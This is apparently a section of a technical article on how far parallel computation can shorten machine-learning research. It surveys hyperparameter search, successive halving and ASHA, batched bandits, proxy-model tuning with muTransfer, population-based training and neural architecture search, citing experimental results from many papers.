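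If a fraction $q = 5\%$ of combinations is good enough, 59 randomly sampled combinations will include at least one of them with 95% probability, regardless of the number of hyperparameters. But $q$ may be tiny if many hyperparameters have to be right at once.

*Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) measured this fraction for language models. It counted a combination as close to the best if its loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text, was within 0.1 bits per character of the lowest achievable. In the paper's search range, 7.9% of combinations met this threshold for a model with 4 million weights and 28.1% for one with 134 million. By the formula, a 95% chance of success requires 37 random runs for the small model and ten for the larger one.

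### Stopping weak runs early

Many bad settings produce visibly poor results long before training ends. Successive halving therefore trains every setting briefly, keeps the best, and trains those for longer. *A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with nine settings, of which a third survive each stage, or "rung".

| Rung | Settings | Units of training each | Total units |
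|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Top | 1 | 9 | 9 |

The search uses 27 units of machine time instead of the 81 needed to train all nine settings fully. If each surviving network continues from a **checkpoint**, a saved copy of its weights, instead of starting again, nine machines can finish in nine units of time, the length of one full training run. The search still has three rounds, but the earlier ones are short and count toward the final network's full training.

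In practice, some machines sit idle. The team can't choose the survivors until every network on a rung has finished, and some settings, such as a large number of layers, make training much slower. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, adds that the number of settings on a rung may not divide evenly among the machines, which also leaves some idle.

ASHA, the asynchronous version that Li, Jamieson and colleagues introduced, doesn't wait. Whenever a machine becomes free, the program does the following:

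1. It looks, from the highest rung down, for a setting that ranks in the top third of the results so far on its rung and hasn't moved up yet.
2. If it finds one, it trains that setting for longer, on the next rung.
3. If it finds none, it starts a new random setting on the bottom rung.

As soon as three settings on the bottom rung have results, ASHA promotes the best one. A later result may show that the promotion was a mistake, so ASHA is a form of speculation based on a provisional ranking. These mistakes waste fairly little compute. Li, Jamieson and colleagues estimate that ASHA wrongly promotes roughly $\sqrt{n}$ of the $n$ settings on the bottom rung, which is 10% of 100 settings but only 1% of 10,000.

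"A System for Massively Parallel Hyperparameter Tuning" tested ASHA, an asynchronous version of successive halving, with 25 machines on two image-recognition tasks. On the easier task, ASHA found a good setting about ten times as fast as with one machine. The search needed no more than a few hundred settings, so it didn't need all 25 machines. On the harder task, the time fell from about 700 minutes with one machine to less than 25, a speedup roughly proportional to the number of machines. Training times on that task averaged 30 minutes with a standard deviation of 27, and the version of successive halving that waits for each rung to finish did much worse.

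The largest test used 500 machines to tune an LSTM, an older type of language model. The whole experiment ran for weeks, but ASHA found a good setting in about the time it takes to train one model fully. It reached a chosen level of accuracy about three times as fast as Vizier, Google's internal tuning service. However, because of a bug in the code, Vizier ran without its rule for stopping weak runs early. Li, Jamieson and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that such rules make Vizier about three times as fast, so with the rule working it might have matched ASHA's speed.

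Early stopping can also discard settings that would have won in the end. Mlodozeniec, Ablin and colleagues (2025), in *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration*, tested 4,842 schedules for lowering the learning rate during training. The best schedule for a short run was never the opening part of the best schedule for a longer one. Lowering the rate improves the loss soon afterwards but slows later progress, so a ranking halfway through favours schedules that lower it too early. (Population-based training, which changes settings during a run, faces the same difficulty.)

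Even when early stopping works, the search can't end before the winning network has finished training. A team can train each network faster by using several graphics processors (GPUs), but it then tests fewer networks. Li, Jamieson and colleagues describe an image model that needs 24 days on one GPU. They estimate that a team that wants at least 75% efficiency should use no more than 16 GPUs per model. At exactly 75%, 16 GPUs would train the model in two days. A team with 128 GPUs could then train eight models every two days, or 96 in 24 days, compared with 128 if it gave each model a single GPU. It would complete a quarter fewer runs but could learn from earlier results 11 times.

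### Choosing the next setting before the last result is in

Random search chooses settings without using earlier results. Bayesian optimization uses those results to fit a statistical model that predicts the loss at every untested setting and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The program tests the setting with the largest expected improvement over the best result so far, updates the model and repeats. *Algorithms for Hyper-Parameter Optimization* proposed two sequential methods of this kind.

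With one machine, the serial depth equals the number of tests. With ten machines, the program has to choose nine more settings before the first result arrives, and repeating the same calculation would give the same setting every time. A common solution, called the "constant liar", is to assign the pending run a fixed value, such as the average loss so far, and update the model as if that were the real result. The updated model usually recommends a different setting. The program repeats this until every machine is busy, and replaces each placeholder value when the real result arrives. A pessimistic placeholder spreads the tests out, while an optimistic one lets them cluster around the setting that currently looks best.

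Li, Jamieson and colleagues expect this parallel version to do worse, for the same number of tests, than the sequential one, which chooses each setting with a more accurate model. They don't measure the difference. A team with many machines may well accept a worse result to get an answer earlier.

BOHB combines Bayesian optimization with successive halving. In a test with 25 machines, ASHA found a good setting 1.5 times as fast as BOHB on the easier image task, although BOHB's final setting was slightly better. On the harder task, BOHB tended to select settings that were slow to train, and it did worse than plain successive halving. Choosing settings cleverly seems to matter less when a team can test hundreds of them, at least on tasks like these.

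### A million candidates in six rounds

When machines are plentiful, the number of rounds a search needs depends on how much each test reveals about untested candidates. In the earlier search for a catalyst, a failed test ruled out only one candidate. Learning rates have an order, so testing one can also provide information about others.

Suppose a team wants the highest learning rate at which a network still trains without diverging, and it has a million candidates listed from lowest to highest. A test in the middle of the list eliminates half of it, so 20 successive tests are enough, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. With nine evenly spaced tests at once, the results leave only a tenth of the list. In general, $m$ tests per round divide the list into $m+1$ parts, and the search ends after $r$ rounds, where

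$$(m+1)^r \ge 1{,}000{,}000$$

| Tests per round | Rounds | Total tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 3 | 10 | 30 |
| 9 | 6 | 54 |
| 99 | 3 | 297 |
| 999 | 2 | 1,998 |
| 999,999 | 1 | 999,999 |

Running nine tests at a time cuts the search from 20 rounds to six and takes 34 extra tests, which is worthwhile. Going from nine to 99 takes 243 more tests and saves only three more rounds. Running every branch in advance involves the same tradeoff. Seven tests in one round narrow the search as much as three halvings, just as seven runs covered three two-way steps.

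The best learning rate is harder to find than the highest stable one. As the learning rate increases, the loss usually falls and then rises, and the lowest point may be on either side of the best test. Nine tests therefore leave about a fifth of the range instead of a tenth, and narrowing the range to a millionth takes nine rounds instead of six. But a learning rate doesn't need to be that precise. Two rounds of nine tests narrow the range to a twenty-fifth, which is often enough.

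### Slot machines with delayed results

Real tests are noisy, and in some settings a bad choice does harm during the search. Statisticians study this with the "multi-armed bandit", a row of slot machines with different average payoffs that the player doesn't know. The player makes $T$ plays, and the regret is the total payoff lost compared with always playing the best machine. In a clinical trial, the machines are treatments and the plays are patients. Doctors often have to wait months for results, so they can change the allocation only a few times. The player in a *batched* bandit is restricted in the same way, seeing results only at the end of each batch.

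Receiving results in a few batches is nearly as good as receiving one immediately after every play. *Batched bandit problems* (Perchet and colleagues, 2015) analyzed two machines, and *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem* (Gao, Han and colleagues, 2019) extended the analysis to any number. With two machines, the worst-case regret over $T$ plays is around $\sqrt{T}$ even with immediate results, and about $\log\log T$ batches are enough to come close to it.

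Ignoring constant factors, after $t$ plays the player can detect any difference in payoff larger than about $1/\sqrt{t}$ and drop the worse machine. If both machines remain, each further play loses at most about $1/\sqrt{t}$, so the next batch can continue until play $\sqrt{T\,t}$ without losing more than about $\sqrt{T}$ in total. With a million plays, the first batch ends after 1,000 plays, and the next three end after about 31,600, 178,000 and 422,000. The player can then make all the remaining plays in a fifth and final batch. A trillion plays would need only about one more batch.

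This guarantee is for the worst case, in which the machines are almost equally good. If one machine is clearly better, immediate results allow a much smaller regret, and the player needs more batches to match it. *Regret Bounds for Batched Bandits* (2019) gives a method whose guaranteed regret over $T$ plays with $B$ batches is about $T^{1/B}$ times the guarantee with immediate results. For a million plays, this factor is 1,000 with two batches, ten with six and two with 20. Gao and colleagues proved that no method can do much better, since a player needs almost as many batches to reach the smallest possible regret. *Batched Thompson Sampling* (Kalkanlı and Özgür, 2021) gives similar guarantees for a popular method that plays each machine about as often as it seems likely to be the best.

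A team tuning a network cares only about the setting it finally chooses, so its regret during the search matters little beyond the cost of the runs. The bandit player also starts with a complete list of machines, which researchers don't have when the next idea depends on understanding why the last one failed.

### When extra machines hardly help

Results from optimization theory are much less encouraging. Suppose we want the lowest point of a bowl-shaped (convex) function of $d$ variables. Each query reveals the height and slope at one point, and we can make many queries in every round. With one variable, this is like the search through an ordered list. But with 100 variables, trying every combination of ten evenly spaced values per variable would take $10^{100}$ queries.

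A cleverer choice of points doesn't solve the problem. *Lower Bounds for Parallel and Randomized Convex Optimization* (2018) traces this research to Arkadi Nemirovski, who proved in 1994 that for some functions the number of rounds must be at least proportional to

$$\left(\frac{d}{\ln(2Kd)}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $K$ is the number of queries per round. (A further factor depends on the accuracy required.) Because $K$ appears only inside a logarithm, extra machines barely matter. For a function of a million variables, the expression is 41 with one query per round and 33 with a million.

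*Parallelization does not Accelerate Convex Optimization* (Balkanski and Singer, 2018) proved a related result for functions with sharp creases. A method limited to about $d^{1/3}$ rounds can't converge faster than one that makes a single query per round, even if its number of queries per round grows as a fixed power of $d$. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) extended this range to about $\sqrt{d}$ rounds, or roughly 1,000 rounds for a million variables. Beyond that point parallel queries do help, and the paper proposes a faster method for those cases.

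The difficult functions are built from many sloping planes, and a function's value at any point is the height of the highest plane there. At the start, every query in the round lands on the same plane. A query can reveal the next plane only if it moves in one particular direction, and a guess made in advance will almost certainly miss that direction among a million possibilities. Each round therefore reveals roughly one new plane.

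These are worst-case results, and the loss of a real neural network is neither convex nor designed to be difficult. But they fit what happens in practice, where training adjusts millions or billions of weights over thousands of sequential steps, while tuning a few hyperparameters takes one or two rounds.

Tuning becomes harder to do in parallel as the number of hyperparameters grows. Mlodozeniec and colleagues tuned settings separately for 13 kinds of component in a language model. Random search failed unless they carefully adjusted the search ranges by hand, because either every run diverged or the ranges left out the best settings. Standard Bayesian optimization also often failed. They eventually searched at random near the best settings found so far, which works better but makes later tests depend on earlier ones.

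Hyperparameter sweeps may be easier for larger models. Lourie and colleagues estimated how many independent directions in hyperparameter space really affect the loss, and found that the number fell to about one as their models grew. But their largest model had only 268 million weights, and they note that the result might change under other scaling rules, such as maximal update parametrization (μP).

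### Tuning a small model instead of the large one

The methods so far reduce the number of rounds, but each round still lasts as long as its longest run. Tuning on a **proxy**, a small model that stands in for the large one, shortens the runs. The best settings for a small model may be wrong for a large one, but the μP rules, described earlier, are meant to keep them the same at every width. *Tensor Programs V* (2022), by Greg Yang and colleagues, introduced this way of tuning under the name μTransfer.

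To choose settings for BERT-large, a language model with 350 million weights, Yang's team tried 256 random combinations on a model with 13 million. Each small run needed about 1/220 of the computation of a full one, partly because it had a tenth of the training steps. All 256 runs used about as much computation as training BERT-large once. For a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion weights, the team tuned the settings on a model 168 times smaller, which took 7% as much computation as the final training run.

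The tuned model did about as well as a GPT-3 model twice its size, but tuning was only part of the reason. The tuned model also used more precise arithmetic and a different method of tracking word positions from the original. The team discovered only afterwards that its rerun of the original had used the old position method by mistake.

A smaller test on machine translation gives a cleaner comparison. The same computing budget allowed either five runs of the full model or 64 runs of a proxy model a quarter as wide. In the median search, the 64 proxy runs led to a slightly better translation score, 35.33 compared with 35.00. When the team copied the settings without the μP rules, training diverged.

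μTransfer doesn't work for every setting. *Tensor Programs V* excludes those whose main purpose is to stop a model from memorising its training data, because the right amount depends on the size of the data set as well as the model. The best settings can also change with depth. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026), which proposes a competing method, finds that μP works well across width in image models but not when the large model is much deeper than the proxy.

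Mlodozeniec and colleagues added rules for depth, batch size and length of training. They tuned a model with 50 million weights and used the settings, without further tuning, in a run with about 600 times the computation. Tuning each kind of component separately made training 2.3 times as fast at the small scale and 1.32 times as fast at the large one.

It isn't obvious why a proxy should work. As *Tensor Programs V* points out, the small model must be large enough for its best settings to match the large model's, yet still perform much worse, since otherwise the large model would be unnecessary. *Fast Learning Rate Transfer in Shallow Linear Networks at Growing Training Horizons* (2026) studies when both conditions hold in a simplified kind of network. Longer training runs are a particular difficulty, and developers usually train larger models for longer.

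### 3,700 models and a formula

A team can also find good settings without theory by training models of several sizes, finding the best settings for each and fitting a curve. For *Predictable Scale*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this at the Chinese company StepFun. They trained 3,700 language models using nearly a million GPU-hours, at a cost of more than $1 million. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor in use for one hour. The settings came from a fixed grid, so most of the models could have been trained at the same time. With 10,000 GPUs, a million GPU-hours take a little over four days.

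For a model with $N$ weights and $D$ tokens of training data (a token is a word or part of one), they found a best learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$ of

$$\eta = 1.79\,N^{-0.713}D^{0.307} \qquad B = 0.58\,D^{0.571}$$

The batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between weight updates. For a model with a billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, the formulas give a learning rate of about 0.0016 and a batch size of about 1.1 million tokens. The team had left this case out when fitting the formulas. It then trained 120 models of this size to find the true optimum, and the formulas' settings gave a loss within 0.09% of the lowest.

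Later studies cast doubt on the learning-rate formula, however. Zhou, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?*, fitted their own formula to models of up to 3 billion weights. It beat μTransfer on models of 4 and 12 billion weights trained on 500 billion tokens. But in their formula the best learning rate falls as the amount of data grows, while in StepFun's it rises. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) also reports that longer training favours a lower rate. This table shows how the best rate changes, according to each formula, if the amount of training data doubles:

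| Formula | Change in best learning rate |
|---|---|
| Li, Zheng and colleagues | +24% |
| *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* | −21% |
| Zhou and colleagues | −22% |
| Mlodozeniec and colleagues | −29% |

Part of the disagreement comes from the batch size. StepFun's formula increases it by about half when the amount of data doubles, and a larger batch usually needs a higher learning rate. But even with that larger batch, the rule that Mlodozeniec and colleagues use would lower the learning rate by about 14%. The studies also decay the learning rate differently during training, which may explain some of the remaining disagreement. A team that copies one of these formulas should probably also copy the rest of its training recipe.

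The loss changes little near the best settings. The second part of StepFun's project, also called *Predictable Scale* (2025), relies on this and aims only for settings that are good enough. In the 120-model test, the worst of the older formulas came within 1% of the lowest loss. But lowering the loss by the last 1% can take a lot of extra training, so a laboratory planning a very expensive run may still want a better estimate.

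### Where small models mislead

Researchers often complain that results from small models don't hold for large ones. Lourie and colleagues blame poor tuning for much of this. They tried to fit a scaling law, a curve that predicts the loss from a model's size and the amount of data, to models with 4 to 34 million weights. When they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters at each size, they saw no pattern. With 16, the pattern was still too noisy to use, and with 64 it was clear but imprecise. The curve accurately predicted the loss of larger models only when they tried 256.

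That many runs are feasible because the models are small. Training one model with a billion weights takes as much compute as training 64 models with 134 million, 1,024 with 34 million or 65,536 with 4 million.

To show what this makes possible, Lourie and colleagues revisited an old question about transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The original design normalised the signal after each block of calculations, and researchers took nearly three years to settle that normalising it before each block is better. Lourie and colleagues compared the two designs with 1,535 small runs, which together used about as much computation as four or five runs with a billion weights. Most of the evidence favoured the newer design, and no run depended on another's results. But the researchers already knew the answer, and one of their two ways of extending the curves suggested that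 the old design would eventually do better at sizes larger than those they tested. It's also doubtful that a lack of parallel runs caused the original delay, since it took a theoretical analysis to really settle the question.

Small models are less reliable for choosing training data. *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) reports that a slight increase in the learning rate can reverse which of two data sets looks better. A fair comparison would tune the settings for each data set, but that multiplies the number of runs. The paper instead recommends training the small models at a much lower learning rate than usual, because their losses then correlate strongly with those of tuned models. Lourie and colleagues restrict their method to changes in the model, because models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities only when the data stay the same. They also cite an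 earlier finding that as few as 39% of the tasks used to test language models improve predictably with scale.

Some abilities appear only in larger models, so even a well-tuned small model won't show them. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) argues more generally that experiments with small models can't establish on their own that their results apply to large ones. A laboratory can test a thousand recipes on small models in a single round, but it then has to wait for at least one more, much longer run to learn whether the best recipe still works at full size.

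## Population-based training: tuning inside a single training run

A hyperparameter sweep usually keeps each network's settings fixed until training ends, so a team that wants to act on the results has to start another round from scratch. Population-based training (PBT) changes the settings during training. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) introduced the method, which trains many networks side by side and periodically overwrites the weak ones with copies of the strong ones.

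### Copy a leader, then change its settings

A typical version works like this:

1. The program starts a population of networks with different hyperparameters and trains them in parallel.
2. At intervals, it scores each network on the measure the team cares about, such as points in a game.
3. If a network is in the bottom 20%, the program replaces its weights and hyperparameters with those of a random network from the top 20%.
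4. It multiplies each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random.
5. Training continues from the copied weights, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the run ends. The team keeps the best network.

Each machine can carry out these steps on its own by reading the other networks' scores and checkpoints from shared storage. As in ASHA, fast networks don't have to wait for slow ones.

Suppose four networks train for 12 days and are compared every three days. For simplicity, only the worst network copies the best, and it always halves the learning rate. The table shows invented accuracies for each network, with learning rates (in thousandths) in brackets.

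| Day | A | B | C | D | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% (8) | 46% (4) | 40% (2) | 30% (1) | D copies A, rate becomes 4 |
| 6 | 56% (8) | 58% (4) | 54% (2) | 62% (4) | C copies D, rate becomes 2 |
| 9 | 58% (8) | 64% (4) | 70% (2) | 67% (4) | A copies C, rate becomes 1 |
| 12 | 76% (1) | 66% (4) | 74% (2) | 69% (4) | Training ends |

A wins with weights that trained for three days in A at a learning rate of 0.008, then three in D at 0.004, three in C at 0.002 and three in A again at 0.001. They therefore followed a schedule that no single learning rate would have reproduced. A rate of 0.001 was the best choice for the last three days but the worst for the first three.

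The team compared settings four times in 12 days, whereas four rounds of full-length runs would have taken 48. In the earlier formula, $T = D(t+a)$, dividing a run of length $L$ into $D$ rounds makes each round last $L/D$, so

$$T = D\left(\frac{L}{D} + a\right) = L + D\,a$$

Here $a$ is only the time a computer takes to score and copy the networks. The number of rounds hardly affects the total because each round continues from the previous round's weights.

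PBT also avoids searching every schedule. Four possible rates in each of four periods make 256 schedules, and a run with more periods would have far more. PBT drops most of them early, so it needs fewer machines, but it can discard a schedule that starts slowly and would have ended well.

Copying works because all the networks have the same structure, so any of them can use another's weights. Plain PBT therefore can't easily tune something like the width of a network, since the copied weights would no longer fit. Similar compatibility allowed the Manhattan Project to combine its uranium plants, but not its two bomb designs.

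### What the first experiments found

Jaderberg and colleagues tested PBT on games, translation and image generation.

| Task | Networks in population | Without PBT | With PBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 levels in a 3D world | 40 | 93% of human score | 106% |
| Four Atari games | 80 | 147% of human score | 181% |
| Six StarCraft II mini-games | 30 | 36% of human score | 39% |
| English–German translation (BLEU score) | 32 | 22.30 | 22.65 |
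| Image generation (Inception score) | 45 | 6.45 | 6.89 |

For the games, PBT was compared with random search using the same number of networks. The translation baseline used settings that came from extensive manual tuning and Bayesian optimization. PBT beat those settings only slightly, but it did so in one run, and its learning-rate schedule closely resembled the hand-made one. The translation result is probably the paper's best evidence that PBT can replace successive rounds of tuning.

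In the Atari experiments, adding machines generally raised scores more with copying than without it. Random search is a form of best-of-N, since its networks exchange nothing. Increasing the population from 10 to 80 raised the best score by 8% to 18% with random search, depending on the game, and by 17% to 100% with PBT. With only 10 networks, though, PBT did worse than random search on two of the four games. Jaderberg and colleagues recommend a population of at least 20 to 40, and found diminishing returns beyond that.

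In a test with 20 networks on four of the 3D levels, copying both weights and hyperparameters beat random search on all four. Copying only weights beat it on two levels, and copying only hyperparameters beat it on one.

### Capture the Flag and StarCraft

DeepMind then used PBT to train agents to play Capture the Flag, a team game, in the video game Quake III Arena. *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) describes a population of 30 agents that learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions. Wins are too rare to be a useful reward on their own, so each agent also had an internal table of how much to value events such as picking up a flag. An agent that seemed likely to lose to another copied the other agent's weights, hyperparameters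 and table, with occasional random changes of 20%. The agent then played at least 1,000 games before changing again, which gave the new settings time to take effect.

The trained agents won more often than strong human players. Two professional game testers practised against a pair of them for 12 hours and still won only a quarter of their games. PBT doesn't fully explain these results, because it was one of several innovations and the agents also reacted about twice as fast as people. But the population was an unusually efficient use of compute here, because the researchers needed a varied set of teammates and opponents anyway, and its members filled those roles for one another.

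AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, used a "league" of agents. A network first imitated human games, and the league then branched out from that network over hundreds of iterations (DeepMind, 2019). *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8% of officially ranked players. The league's purpose was to develop strategies and counter-strategies, so its results are weak evidence about tuning hyperparameters, although later researchers often count AlphaStar as a success for PBT.

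### Winning early and losing later

PBT's main weakness is that it judges each setting by a short stretch of training. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) warns that this greedy selection can make PBT perform worse than a good hand-tuned schedule.

*Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways this happens. In "hyperparameter collapse", networks with low learning rates look better at the next comparison, as they do when a sweep stops weak runs early. The program keeps copying them and lowering the rate until no network can learn anything substantially new. In "diversity collapse", repeated copying fills the population with near-identical networks. In each of the 2017 experiments that traced the networks' ancestry, all the final networks descended from one starting network.

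Doulazmi and colleagues trained 32 agents to control simulated robots, comparing them every million steps. These are the scores for a two-legged walker:

| Method | After 50 million steps | After 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 3,309 | 7,005 |
| PBT | 3,822 | 3,870 |
| Multiple-frequencies PBT | 3,852 | 9,545 |

PBT was ahead of random search early on and then barely improved. After a billion steps it was behind on four of the five robots, so a short test would have made PBT look like the better method.

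Comparing the agents less often makes each comparison more informative but allows fewer of them. Most of the slower versions of PBT beat random search, but the best interval varied from robot to robot. The multiple-frequencies version therefore splits the population into four groups of eight, which make changes every 1, 10, 25 and 50 million steps. An agent that copies from a slower group takes both the weights and the hyperparameters, while one that copies from a faster group takes only the weights, so that short-sighted settings don't spread to the slow groups. This version scored highest on all five robots at both points in the table. It needs no more agents than ordinary PBT, but 32 agents is still a fairly large population.

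Population-based bandits, or PB2, tries to reduce that number. In *Provably Efficient Online Hyperparameter Optimization with Population-Based Bandits*, Parker-Holder, Nguyen and Roberts (2020) argued that changing the settings at random wastes computing power, which small laboratories lack. PB2 still copies weights from strong agents to weak ones, but it chooses the new hyperparameters by Bayesian optimization. It needs far fewer agents than PBT typically does and has a mathematical guarantee of efficiency. A later version, *Tuning Mixed Input Hyperparameters on the Fly for Efficient Population Based AutoRL* (2021), also handles settings chosen from a list of options instead of numbers.

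Better choices of settings don't cure the greed, though. In the robot tests, PB2 matched or beat PBT on most tasks but still fell behind random search in the long run. (Those tests used 32 agents, and PB2 is meant for populations of about eight.)

Some of PBT's benefit comes from copying weights, even without hyperparameter tuning. Doulazmi and colleagues gave every agent the same fixed hyperparameters and only copied weights between them. On some robots this beat 32 independent runs, because it spread the weights of agents that had happened to find a good way to move.

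### Language models

Almost ten years after its invention, PBT is still rare in language model development. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (Xu, Petrenko and colleagues, 2026) reports that it has seen little use in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions, reason or act. The study is one of the first systematic tests, and it uses reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as logic puzzles.

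Most of the tests used eight copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion weights. Each copy ran on four GPUs for 66 hours, or 2,112 GPU-hours in total for all eight. Xu and colleagues compared PBT with eight independent runs that used the same amount of compute. The table gives test scores in per cent over the last fifth of training. "Best" means the model that scored highest on separate validation tasks, which is the one a team would normally keep.

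| Test | Independent, average | PBT, average | Independent, best | PBT, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles (Enigmata) | 75.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.1 |
| Maths, science and coding (Nemotron) | 49.3 | 60.6 | 56.8 | 62.0 |
| Everyday app tasks (AppWorld, normal) | 77.0 | 84.7 | 78.5 | 86.9 |
| Everyday app tasks (AppWorld, challenge) | 56.8 | 63.2 | 68.4 | 64.2 |

Xu and colleagues emphasise the average across eight models, where PBT always does better. But a company would release only the best model, and PBT's advantage there is less consistent. It almost disappears on the puzzles and reverses on the harder app tasks.

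The most relevant result for shortening research is that PBT worked well even from poor starting settings. Xu and colleagues had tuned their normal settings by hand over successive trial runs. They then repeated the puzzle training from plausible but poor settings, including a learning rate that was too high. The independent runs improved at first, then deteriorated to an average of 40.9%. PBT reached 76.4%, slightly more than the average of the independent runs with hand-tuned settings. On this one task, a single population run therefore replaced most of the manual tuning, although people still chose the ranges it searched.

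Copying weights raised the average score on the Nemotron tasks from 52.2%, with hyperparameter changes alone, to 60.6% with full PBT. Eight new runs that used the population's final settings throughout did better than the original independent runs but worse than PBT. Increasing the population to 16 models raised the best single puzzle score from 79.4% to 81.0% but took twice the computing.

*PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) used a population for a different purpose, with four "teacher" models writing coding problems for four "students" to solve. Every ten steps, it replaced the weakest teacher and the weakest student. Some replacements combined the weights of two models instead of copying one. The average score on maths tests was 38.2%, compared with 34.1% for a single model that wrote and solved its own problems. However, the single model did both jobs with only as much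 computing as one member of the population, so some of the gain may come from the extra computing or from separating the two roles.

### The cost of full-size copies

Both language model studies saved memory with LoRA, which freezes the original model and trains a small adapter. Castanyer and colleagues note that a model may take up tens of gigabytes while an adapter takes up tens of megabytes. All their adapters share one copy of the model, and swapping adapters takes seconds. They considered a population of complete models impractical even for models with 7 billion weights.

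Pretraining, the long first stage on general text, updates all of a model's weights, so adapters don't solve the problem there. If pretraining one model takes 90 days on a laboratory's whole cluster, pretraining a population of 20 on the same cluster would take 1,800 days, or nearly five years. The laboratory could buy 20 clusters, but it would probably prefer to use them to train one much better model. PBT saves wall-clock time only if the laboratory has enough spare machines to train the whole population at once.

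Tuning with small proxy models also takes much less computation than PBT. It added only 7% when Greg Yang's team tuned a version of GPT-3, while a population of 20 full-size models would add 1,900%. PBT's special advantages probably also matter less in pretraining, where the data don't depend on what the model does. In reinforcement learning, the data change as the agent's behaviour changes, so the best settings tend to change too, and luck makes a large difference between runs.

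A compromise is to run PBT on small models and reuse the resulting schedule on larger ones, which cost more to train. *Population Based Augmentation* (2019) does this for image recognition, using a schedule for altering the training images. Reusing a learning-rate schedule this way is riskier, because the best schedule depends on the length of the run.

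## Neural architecture search: thousands of trained networks against human design

Population-based training keeps a network's structure fixed, because copied weights no longer fit once the structure changes. Neural architecture search automates the choice of structure, meaning the operations a network performs and the connections between them, by training many candidate networks and comparing them. In three well-known searches between 2016 and 2018, researchers at Google trained more than 50,000 networks and compared the winners with the best human designs. This is probably the largest public test of whether trying many designs can replace human insight. The searches roughly matched the best human designs, but they used building blocks that people had invented, and people soon caught up by improving older designs.

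### How a search works

An architecture search has a search space (the set of allowed architectures), a search method (the rule for choosing which ones to try next) and an evaluation (the method for scoring them).

Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, searched for a network to classify CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 tiny photographs in ten classes. Their networks consisted mainly of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns. Each layer had four options each for filter height, filter width and number of filters, which makes 64 kinds of layer. There are about $10^{27}$ possible networks with 15 such layers, not counting the different ways to connect the layers.

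A separate network, called the controller, wrote out each architecture one choice at a time. The program trained the resulting network for 50 passes through the data and measured its accuracy on 5,000 images that it hadn't trained on. It then updated the controller by reinforcement learning. If the controller has weights $\theta$ and makes choices $a_1, \dots, a_T$ for each of $m$ networks, and network $k$ earns a reward $R_k$ based on its accuracy, the weights move in the direction

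$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta \log P(a_t \mid a_1,\dots,a_{t-1};\theta)\,(R_k-b)$$

where $b$ is a running average of earlier rewards. Choices that led to a better network than usual become more likely, and choices that led to a worse one become less likely.

### 12,800 networks in 16 rounds

A hundred copies of the controller ran at once, each training eight networks at a time, which kept 800 GPUs busy. The search trained 12,800 networks in total, so each copy could learn from its own results only about 16 times. The serial depth was therefore roughly 16, though the copies ran asynchronously rather than in strict rounds.

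*Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2017) reports that the search took 28 days, while the survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2023) reports two weeks. If it took 28 days, that search used 22,400 GPU-days, or 61 years on a single GPU.

Zoph and colleagues then greatly reduced the computation needed for the search by changing the search space. They had noticed that successful human designs repeat the same small pattern of operations many times, so they had the controller design only two small blocks, or "cells", and stacked copies of these into a full network. They searched on CIFAR-10 and reused the best cells, with fresh weights, for ImageNet, which has more than a million larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They called the result NASNet.

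Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, replaced the controller with evolution and called their best network AmoebaNet. Their program kept a population of 100 trained networks. At each step, it picked 25 at random, copied the architecture of the best one with a random change, and trained the new network from scratch. It then removed the oldest network. Removing the worst is more common, but it can let a network that scored well by luck stay for the whole search.

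| Search | Networks trained | GPUs at once | GPU-days | Networks in sequence on each GPU | Result | Best human design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | 12,800 | 800 | 22,400 | 16 | 3.65% error (CIFAR-10) | 3.46% error |
| NASNet | 20,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 40 | 82.7% accuracy (ImageNet) | 82.7% accuracy |
| AmoebaNet | 20,000 | 450 | 3,150 | 44 | 82.8% accuracy (ImageNet) | 82.7% accuracy |

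The GPU-days aren't strictly comparable, because NASNet's GPUs were faster than those in the other two searches.

None of the searches beat people by much. Zoph and Le's network was slightly better than one version of DenseNet, a human design with 3.74% error, but worse than a newer version with 3.46%. NASNet beat the best published human design by 1.2 percentage points but only tied with SENet, which was unpublished at the time. NASNet did need 44% less computation per image than SENet. Real and colleagues reached 83.9% with an AmoebaNet more than five times as large, though some of that gain presumably came from its size.

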